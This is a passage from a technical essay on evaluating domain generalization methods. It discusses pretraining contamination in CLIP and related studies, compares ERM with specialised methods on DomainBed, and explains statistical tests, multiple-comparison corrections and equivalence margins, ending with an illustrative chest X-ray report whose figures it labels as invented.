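Yu and colleagues split the six domains of DomainNet into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other, and did the same with NICO++. They measured leakage as the gain in accuracy from using oracle selection instead of pooled source validation when a single configuration had to be used for one, two or three target domains.

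| Target domains | One target (points) | Two targets | Three targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

An oracle's gain can't grow when it has to choose one configuration for all targets. Suppose one configuration scores 70% and 60% on two targets and another scores 66% and 65%. An oracle that chooses separately for each target averages 67.5%, but one that has to choose a single configuration averages 65.5%. The experiment therefore measures only how much the gain shrinks, which ranges from 35% to 79% with three targets, and some leakage remains.

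Testing on several targets is also closer to real use, where one model has to work at many new sites, and it reduces the number of models to train. However, it leaves fewer source domains for training. On datasets with only four domains, Yu and colleagues kept to one target.

### Taking the drawings out of web data

ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs, so sketches are still fairly new to a network pretrained on it, but not to CLIP, which learned from web images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of CLIP's accuracy on drawings depends on having seen drawings.

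An earlier study by several of the same researchers had removed near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that it still did well. But at least 11 million other drawings, paintings and similar images remained in the data. To rule out domain contamination, they had to remove the whole domain:

1. They started from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with captions, and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200 million images.
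2. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and images with flat or simplified texture as renditions.
3. They trained classifiers on these labels and set the thresholds so that 98% of the images accepted into each class were correct on validation data.
4. They applied the classifiers to the whole collection, which gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. The strict thresholds left most images in neither set.

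By this method, between 7.9% and 13.9% of the web images were renditions, compared with between 0.4% and 1.2% of ImageNet. The standard test domains were also mixed. In hand-labelled samples of 1,000 images, about 10% of DomainNet's paintings were natural images, and 11% of its photographs were renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore cleaned the test sets too.

They then trained CLIP models from random weights on 57 million images each and tested them without fine-tuning.

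| Training images | Natural test images (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training set contained no renditions, while accuracy on natural images hardly changed. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so collecting more photographs did not close the gap at that scale.

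Mayilvahanan and colleagues go slightly too far in calling CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to new domains an illusion, because 17.8% accuracy is still far above chance on tasks with hundreds of classes. They also didn't balance the object classes, so removing renditions may have removed some objects as well as a style. Still, replacing under a quarter of the training images more than doubled accuracy on renditions, which is hard to explain by anything except exposure to the domain.

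A sketch domain no longer tests generalisation to a new style when the backbone is CLIP. The experiment doesn't show how ERM compares with specialised methods, though, since nobody fine-tuned these models. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) cites the contamination result but still evaluates its method on the same five DomainBed datasets.

### Images that the pretrained model already recognises

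The team behind ERM++ took another approach and divided the target images instead of the pretraining data. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, used a version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M. CLIP turns an image $x$ into a vector $g(x)$ and a text $t$ into a vector $h(t)$. For an image with label $y$, let $t_y$ be a text such as "a photo of a dog". The alignment score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors before any fine-tuning:

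$$a(x,y)=\frac{\langle g(x),h(t_y)\rangle}{\|g(x)\|\,\|h(t_y)\|}.$$

Teterwak and colleagues discarded images with scores below 0.15, because too many had wrong labels, and images with scores above 0.4, because these often contained the class name as text. They called the remaining images well aligned if they scored above 0.21 and poorly aligned if they scored below it. Every method started from the same weights, trained on the full source domains, and was evaluated separately on each part of the target. The table shows averages over the five DomainBed datasets of ordinary images.

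| Method | Well aligned (%) | Poorly aligned (%) | All images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 | 72.2 |
| Weight averaging from step 600 | 79.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| CLIPood, which stays close to the pretrained weights and outputs | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| MIRO and weight averaging | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
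| Model trained on the target | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

Fine-tuning CLIP with ERM makes it six points less accurate overall. On PACS, accuracy falls from 97.0% to 85.2%. Terra Incognita is the only dataset where fine-tuning helps, raising accuracy from 33.2% to 39.0%. A method that preserved more of CLIP could therefore beat ERM on most of these datasets without learning anything from the source domains.

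ERM's deficit may be partly avoidable. Teterwak and colleagues ran ERM with default settings but used the recommended settings for the specialised methods. A lower learning rate might have preserved more of the pretrained features. Weight averaging alone raises ERM's score to 73.6%, above that of CLIP without fine-tuning.

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretraining instead of learning new features that generalise. Their results support a milder claim, that specialised methods help on both well-aligned and poorly aligned images but leave much more of the problem unsolved where pretraining was weak. On well-aligned images, CLIPood beats ERM by 13.6 points, which is 68% of the gap between ERM and the model trained on the target. On poorly aligned images, it leads by 10.1 points, or 35% of the gap. The most extreme case is Terra Incognita, where the best method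 scores 24.9% on poorly aligned images, compared with 83.2% for the model trained on the target.

The two parts also differ in difficulty. Images with low alignment scores often show small objects in cluttered scenes, and even the model trained on the target does 15 points worse on poorly aligned images. On Office-Home, CLIPood beats that model on the poorly aligned images (63.9% against 61.9%), so the shift alone can't explain CLIPood's low accuracy there. The split also builds in some of the difference, because its threshold of 0.21 is the point where a recent method's accuracy began to rise clearly.

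A high alignment score also doesn't prove that the image was in the pretraining data. Teterwak and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the nearest neighbour of each target image and found some exact copies. But accuracy differed less when they split the images by similarity to the nearest neighbour than when they split them by alignment. On PACS, accuracy was 97.2% for the more similar images and 95.6% for the rest. The similarity split produced its largest difference on Terra Incognita (60.6% against 42.9%), but splitting that dataset by alignment produced a much larger difference for MIRO with weight averaging (62.6% against 24.9%).

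### Text and time series

A common check for language models is to look for runs of words that appear in both the pretraining text and the test. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes searching the pretraining text for runs of 13 or 20 tokens from the test questions, then scoring questions with little and with much overlap separately. On DROP, a reading comprehension test, the larger model scored 81.1 on the 5,904 questions with no overlap, so copied questions can't explain most of its performance. This method finds sample contamination but would miss a question on the same subject in different words.

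Contamination can reverse the effect of fine-tuning. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports on small language models whose pretraining data contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Supervised fine-tuning improved their results when contamination was low and worsened them when it was high. Similarly, CLIPood worsened CLIP's results on the well-aligned PACS images, where it corrected 70 errors but introduced 179, and improved them on the poorly aligned images, where it corrected 62 and introduced 15.

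Test data recorded after pretraining can't have been copied into the pretraining set, but the model may still have trained on other data from the same domain. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) tested large pretrained forecasting models on such later data. Their biggest advantage was still in the domain that made up most of one model's pretraining data, and only that model's family showed this advantage. The paper recommends holding out whole domains as well as dates, which is possible only if developers disclose what they trained on.

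### Why not ban pretraining?

Practitioners use pretrained models because they improve accuracy. On NICO++, ERM scores 49.1% from random weights and 77.5% from supervised ImageNet weights. Banning pretraining would also favour methods that make up for its absence. Mixup's lead over ERM on the same dataset is 9.7 points from random weights, 2.2 from MoCo-v2, 1.4 from supervised weights and 0.2 from MoCo-v3. A practitioner who chose Mixup because of the 9.7-point lead would gain almost nothing with a strong backbone.

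Yu and colleagues accept this point. They recommend using the strongest available weights to reach the highest accuracy, and weights with less leakage to measure what a model learns from the source domains. One study can include both tests. Yu and colleagues add that distribution shift still harms large pretrained models, and that fields such as medicine often lack the diverse data needed to train them.

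### Designs that serve both aims

ERM and the specialised method should start from the same weights. ERM++ appeared to tie with rivals that start from CLIP, but the tie depended on ERM++ starting from different weights. If the specialised method uses CLIP's text encoder, ERM should have it too, for example to initialise the last layer from the class names. The results should also include the pretrained model with only its last layer trained and, if it can already classify, without any fine-tuning. If ERM does worse than either, researchers should check its fine-tuning before comparing it with the specialised method.

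Evaluators should then repeat the comparison with at least one other pretraining source, running a new hyperparameter search for both methods. Ideally the architecture stays the same, so only the pretraining changes. For a sketch target, self-supervised ImageNet weights and CLIP weights make a useful pair, because drawings are rare in ImageNet and common in web data. A lead that appears only with CLIP suggests that the method mainly preserves what CLIP learned in pretraining. That may be valuable in practice, but it isn't evidence of better transfer from the source domains. If the lead appears only with the ImageNet weights, practitioners with access to CLIP have little reason to use the method.

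Scores for familiar and unfamiliar target data should be separate. The available checks need different information and miss different things:

| Check | What it requires | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Search for copies of test examples | the pretraining data | different examples from the same domain |
| Classifier that detects the domain | the pretraining data and some labelled examples | domains that are hard to define |
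| Last layer only against whole network | the pretrained weights | exposure and generally good features |
| Alignment of images with class names | an image-text model and target labels | exposure and easy images |

The researcher should fix the split before training any method and use the same split for all of them. Someone should check the labels of poorly aligned images by hand. Each part of the split also needs its own reference model trained on target data, so that readers can tell an unfamiliar image from one that is simply hard.

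In the chest X-ray example, scans that a new hospital took after the backbone was pretrained can't be in its pretraining data. But if that data included large public collections of chest X-rays, the model may still have learned a lot about this kind of image. The researcher could run the comparison once with that backbone and once with one pretrained only on everyday photographs, and test each trained model on scans from several new hospitals.

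## Measuring the difference and deciding whether it is real

Even a fair experiment on clean data often ends with two methods a point or two apart. Whether the difference is meaningful depends on which numbers the researcher compares and how much they would vary across repeats of the experiment.

### What each number can hide

| Number | What it measures | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Mean target accuracy | performance on an average new domain | losses on some domains behind gains on others |
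| Accuracy on the worst target domain | how bad a new site can get | gains and losses everywhere else |
| Worst-group accuracy | whether the model fails on one kind of example | large uncertainty if the group is small |
| Source accuracy | what the method costs on familiar data | any effect on the target |
| Source accuracy minus target accuracy | how much accuracy drops under the shift | low accuracy on both |
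| Accuracy of a model trained on the target | how much room there is to improve | its dependence on how much target data that model had |

CORAL's result on PACS shows how a mean can mislead. Its mean is 0.7 points above ERM's, but the lead comes from art paintings, where CORAL scores 88.3% and ERM 84.7%. On sketches, the worst domain for both methods, CORAL scores 78.8% and ERM 79.3%. The half-point difference is well within the error, but someone who needs a model for sketches has no reason to prefer CORAL.

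The choice between the mean and the minimum depends on the task. *Wilds* uses average performance when the test domains are new, and worst-domain performance when the model has seen all of them in training, but in different proportions. In its satellite land-use example, accuracy is 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, the worst region.

The lowest of several noisy scores tends to underestimate the true minimum, and the smallest groups have the noisiest scores. If a model has accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent examples, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 4 percentage points for 80% accuracy on 100 patients. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that this formula matched the variation they observed when they resampled the data for three classification tasks. The standard error is larger when examples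 resemble one another, as consecutive photographs from one camera trap do.

A model trained on the target puts a gain in proportion. The share of the available improvement that a method achieves is

$$\frac{A_{\text{method}}-A_{\text{ERM}}}{A_{\text{reference}}-A_{\text{ERM}}},$$

where $A$ is target accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz leave open whether the reference model's accuracy is the true upper limit. It isn't a strict one, since CLIPood beat such a model on part of Office-Home. The ratio also becomes unstable when the reference model is barely better than ERM.

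### A smaller gap with worse accuracy

Suppose ERM and a specialised method have these results:

| | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95 | 74 | 21 |
| Specialised method | 80 | 62 | 18 |

The specialised method has the smaller gap only because it lost more accuracy on the sources than on the target. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023) warns that a gap can shrink this way.

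A more refined measure, effective robustness, compares a model's target accuracy with what its source accuracy would lead us to expect. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) pairs it with relative robustness, the plain change in target accuracy:

$$\rho=A_{\text{target}}^{\text{new}}-\beta\big(A_{\text{source}}^{\text{new}}\big),\qquad \tau=A_{\text{target}}^{\text{new}}-A_{\text{target}}^{\text{ERM}}.$$

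Here $\beta$ is the line fitted to ordinary models. If that line is $z_{\text{target}}=z_{\text{source}}-1$, as in the earlier example, a model with 80% source accuracy should reach about 44% on the target. The specialised method reaches 62%, so its effective robustness is +18 points. But its relative robustness is −12 points, meaning that ERM is 12 points more accurate on the target, so ERM is still the better choice.

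A useful method should therefore improve both measures. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, a 2023 study of training with few examples, found that methods often failed to do this. Miller and colleagues recommend publishing source and target accuracy together so that readers can see the effect on each, but DomainBed's main tables contain only target accuracy.

### Two averages from DomainBed

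The next table gives accuracies with pooled source validation. The last column combines the published standard errors $s$ of the two methods as $\sqrt{s_{\text{CORAL}}^2+s_{\text{ERM}}^2}$.

| Dataset | ERM (%) | MMD (%) | MMD minus ERM | CORAL (%) | CORAL minus ERM | Standard error of CORAL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 51.5 | 0.0 | 51.5 | 0.0 | 0.14 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.9 | −0.1 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 0.10 |
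| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.5 | 0.0 | 78.8 | +1.3 | 0.72 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 84.6 | −0.9 | 86.2 | +0.7 | 0.36 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 66.3 | −0.2 | 68.7 | +2.2 | 0.42 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 42.2 | −3.9 | 47.6 | +1.5 | 2.06 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 23.4 | −17.5 | 41.5 | +0.6 | 0.14 |
| Published mean | 66.6 | 63.3 | −3.3 | 67.5 | +0.9 | 0.32 |

MMD trails ERM by an average of 3.3 points across the seven datasets, and its 17.5-point gap on DomainNet accounts for $17.5/7=2.5$ of them. On the other six datasets, MMD trails by an average of 0.85 points, mostly because of Terra Incognita.

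MMD's DomainNet score and its standard error of 9.5 points suggest that one of three repetitions failed, for example with two scoring 33% and one scoring 4%. The score is hardly better with oracle selection, at 23.5%, so poor selection on the sources is unlikely to be the cause. The search range is a more plausible cause, because DomainBed draws MMD's penalty weight between 0.1 and 10, so no trial could come close to switching the penalty off.

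This 17.5-point loss is not statistically significant under a t-test. With three repetitions and nearly all the noise in MMD's results, the difference would have to exceed about 4.3 standard errors, or 41 points. Publishing every repetition and counting the failures is more informative.

CORAL's lead needs a closer look, because it is ahead on five datasets and tied on two. If the errors on the seven datasets are independent, the standard error of its mean lead is

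$$\frac17\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{7}\big(s_{\text{CORAL},j}^2+s_{\text{ERM},j}^2\big)}=\frac{\sqrt{5.12}}{7}\approx 0.32.$$

The lead is thus 2.8 standard errors. Terra Incognita contributes 83% of the variance, so the standard error of 0.32 is estimated mostly from three runs of each method there, and the evidence is weaker than it would be with many repetitions. The usual correction for unequal variances raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 2 to about 2.7, which gives an interval from just above 0 to 1.8 points.

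Reducing the standard error on Terra Incognita from 2.06 to 0.5 points would take about 51 repetitions per method instead of three. At 80 models per repetition, that is more than 4,000 models per method for one dataset.

The evidence for a difference is clearer on Office-Home, where CORAL leads by 5.2 standard errors. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest judging a method by the probability that it beats another method in a single run. If the errors are roughly normal, that probability is over 99% for CORAL on Office-Home but only about 66% on Terra Incognita.

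### Repeated seeds are not new domains

A standard error computed from repeated training runs measures how much the result would vary on the same target domains. But someone who plans to use the method at a new site needs to know how much the gain varies between domains.

Suppose the true gain varies between domains with standard deviation $\sigma_D$, and the measured gain in one domain varies between repetitions with standard deviation $\sigma_R$. With $D$ target domains and $R$ repetitions in each, the variance of the mean gain is roughly

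$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{D}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{DR}.$$

If the standard deviations across domains and across repetitions within a domain are both 2 points, four domains with three repetitions each give a standard error of 1.15 points. Running ten times as many repetitions reduces it only to 1.02, while doubling the number of domains reduces it to 0.82. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents that learn to act in simulated worlds, similarly splits variance among training seeds, test maps and the noise of a single evaluation.

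On Office-Home, CORAL beats ERM in all four target domains, by 4.0, 2.0, 0.7 and 1.8 points. We can use an exact sign-flip test to check how often gains this consistent would arise by chance. If neither method were better, each gain would be as likely to be negative as positive, so all 16 patterns of signs would be equally likely. Only two of them, all positive and all negative, put the mean this far from zero, so $p=2/16=0.125$. CORAL clearly leads on these four domains, but this is weak evidence that it would lead on a fifth.

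With $n$ domains, this test can't give a p-value below $2/2^n$, so it needs at least six domains to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Repeating the training doesn't change that. Zaveri therefore treated five training seeds on each of 14 targets as 14 observations, not 70.

*Attention Drift Regularization with Adaptive Initialization for Domain-Robust Visual Recognition* (2026) adds a component called CAFC to four objectives (ERM, CORAL, Group DRO and Mixup), trains each with three seeds, and tests the resulting 12 gains per dataset for significance. With ERM on PACS, the gains for the three seeds were 2.2, 3.0 and 1.9 points, so the effect seems repeatable there. But each of the 12 gains is an average over the same four target domains, so the tests can't show that CAFC would help on other domains.

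Repetitions still matter, and they should vary more than just the initial weights. Across five tasks without a domain shift, Bouthillier and colleagues found that resampling the data caused the most variation. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, and hyperparameter search caused about as much as initial weights. If all runs share one data split, averaging them can't remove the effect of that split. DomainBed avoids this by using new splits in each repetition.

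### Paired runs and many comparisons

Pairing can make the same number of runs more informative. The researcher gives both methods the same data splits and seeds, then analyses the differences. If the two scores have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and correlation $r$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2r\sigma_A\sigma_B.$$

If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2.8 points when the scores are uncorrelated and 1.4 when their correlation $r$ is 0.75. Halving the standard deviation reduces the standard error as much as running four times as many repetitions. The calculation for CORAL above assumed no correlation because the published tables don't include the paired differences. If the two methods' scores are positively correlated across splits, the true standard error is smaller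 than 0.32.

Testing many methods makes a false alarm more likely. If thirteen methods are all exactly as good as ERM and each test independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 49%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests $m$. Holm's correction is less strict but gives the same protection. It multiplies the smallest p-value by $m$, the next by $m-1$, and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is smaller than the one before it to match.

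CORAL's mean lead has a p-value of about 0.04 by the calculation above. Correcting for its being the best of thirteen methods raises the p-value to over 0.5. The correction would not apply if someone had named CORAL in advance as the only method of interest. The Office-Home result, with a p-value of about 0.007, remains barely significant after correction for seven datasets, but not after correction for thirteen methods on seven datasets.

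A new experiment protects against false positives better than any statistical correction. Ye and colleagues found that CORAL led by only half a point on Office-Home.

Some researchers build a correction for multiple comparisons into their analysis. *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization* (2025) compares three methods for outlining organs in medical scans across 14 experiments. Its software first tests whether the methods differ at all and only then compares pairs, with a 5% error rate for the whole family of tests. The 14 experiments are not fully independent, though, because they combine a smaller number of datasets in different ways.

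### A smallest gain worth having

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large. Dong and colleagues found a two-point lead that was about as large as the noise between seeds, which is a reason to withhold judgement rather than to call the methods equal.

To show that two methods are practically equal, the researcher first has to decide how large a difference would matter. Suppose a hospital reads 10,000 scans a year, and replacing its current model is worthwhile only if the new one prevents at least 50 errors a year. The smallest gain that matters is then 0.5 percentage points of accuracy. The researcher can also compare a method's gain with what the same effort would add to ERM. Weight averaging adds about two points, so a method that takes as much work and adds only half a point is hard to justify.

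Call this smallest worthwhile gain $\delta$. The researcher then compares it with the 90% interval for the difference, which corresponds to one-sided tests at the 5% level:

| Position of the 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| entirely above $\delta$ | the method is worth having |
| entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ | the methods are practically equivalent |
| entirely below $-\delta$ | the method is worse by an amount that matters |
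| anywhere else | the data don't settle the question |

The second row is the equivalence test TOST (two one-sided tests), because it rejects both losses and gains larger than $\delta$.

The 90% interval for CORAL's mean lead over ERM is about 0.2 to 1.6 points. With $\delta=1$, this result is inconclusive. With $\delta=2$, the same data would show that CORAL and ERM are equivalent, and with $\delta=0.2$ they would just about show that CORAL is worth having. Anyone who sets $\delta$ after seeing the interval can therefore get whichever of these conclusions they prefer.

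### A matched test of feature scaling

*A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (Gupta and Sethi, October 2026) applies most of these principles. The method it tests divides the network's features during training by a number learned for each source domain. Curved geometry inspired the method, but the network is ordinary and makes its predictions from the unscaled features.

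They trained six versions on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, with four targets per dataset and four seeds per target, 384 runs in total. All versions used the same splits, initial weights, augmentation and number of steps, and they chose each checkpoint by source accuracy alone. The table shows five of the six versions.

| Version | PACS (%) | VLCS (%) | Office-Home (%) | Terra Incognita (%) | Mean (%) |
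|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.88 | 77.19 | 70.21 | 47.13 | 70.10 |
| New update procedure, fixed scales, no extra losses | 84.22 | 75.38 | 70.05 | 44.14 | 68.45 |
| Full method | 84.87 | 76.42 | 68.52 | 44.17 | 68.50 |
| Separate scales, no penalty on their differences | 85.28 | 76.17 | 68.36 | 43.70 | 68.38 |
| One shared scale | 85.55 | 76.56 | 68.17 | 43.75 | 68.51 |

The full method is less accurate than ERM on all four datasets, by 1.61 points on average. The 95% t-interval for the average difference is −3.17 to −0.04, which excludes zero. But Gupta and Sethi had chosen the exact sign-flip test as their primary test, with the four datasets as observations. It gives $p=0.125$, or 0.25 after Holm's correction for two tests, so they claim no significant difference.

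With four datasets, the smallest p-value the test can produce is 0.125, so even a loss of 20 points on every dataset would not have been significant. A single comparison would have needed at least six datasets to reach significance, and the stricter of the two corrected comparisons would have needed at least seven.

The second row of the table is more informative than the p-value because it shows that the new update procedure reduces performance about as much as the full method, even with fixed scales and no additional loss terms. The procedure passes each source domain through the network separately, updates the batch normalisation statistics six times per step instead of once, and limits the size of the gradients. Without this control, a reader might have blamed the learned scales for a drop that seems to come from the update procedure.

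The comparison between separate scales and one shared scale avoids this problem because both versions use the same procedure. Separate scales are 0.13 points worse on average, with a 90% interval from −0.43 to 0.17. This interval lies within the chosen margin of ±1 point, so the two versions are practically equivalent on the average of these four datasets. At the final training step, the interval is −1.13 to 0.50, which extends beyond the margin and no longer supports equivalence.

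Two details weaken the claim of equivalence. Gupta and Sethi set the margin after seeing their first results, though before the added runs were complete. The equivalence test also relies on the t-distribution with only four observations, an approximation they declined to rely on when it suggested that the full method was worse than ERM.

The result also covers less than the method's name suggests. A programming error kept one loss term at zero throughout, and the scale cancels out in another. Gupta and Sethi disclose both faults and warn against using their result to dismiss methods that actually operate in curved spaces.

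### A model report

A report on the chest X-ray method from the earlier example might read like this. All the figures are invented.

> We tested whether the method helps a model recognise a collapsed lung when the patient has no chest tube. Before training, we set two conditions for the method: a gain of at least 5 points over ERM on untreated patients, and a loss of no more than 1 point on treated patients. ERM and the method used the same network, initial weights, augmentation, weight averaging and total compute. We trained on six hospitals and tested on eight others. We chose hyperparameters by accuracy on a source hospital that rarely uses chest tubes, which we left out of training for this purpose, and then retrained on all six. We ran both methods five times with the same seeds and splits, averaged the runs within each hospital, and treated the eight hospitals as the observations. We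 measured balanced accuracy, with the same healthy patients in both tests. The method met both conditions. At the new hospitals, accuracy on untreated patients was 62.0% with ERM and 70.0% with the method, a gain of 8.0 points (90% interval 6.4 to 9.6). Accuracy on treated patients was 91.0% with ERM and 90.7% with the method, a change of −0.3 points (90% interval −0.6 to 0.0). The gain on untreated patients ranged from 4 to 12 points across the eight hospitals, and accuracy at the worst hospital rose from 51.0% to 57.0%. On held-out patients from the source hospitals, which we did not set a condition for, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 92.1%. No training run failed. A model trained on data from the new hospitals reached 82.0% on untreated patients, so the method closed 40% of the gap between ERM and that model. We evaluated the target data once. All eight hospitals use scanners of the same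 make as the source hospitals, so we don't know how the method performs on others.
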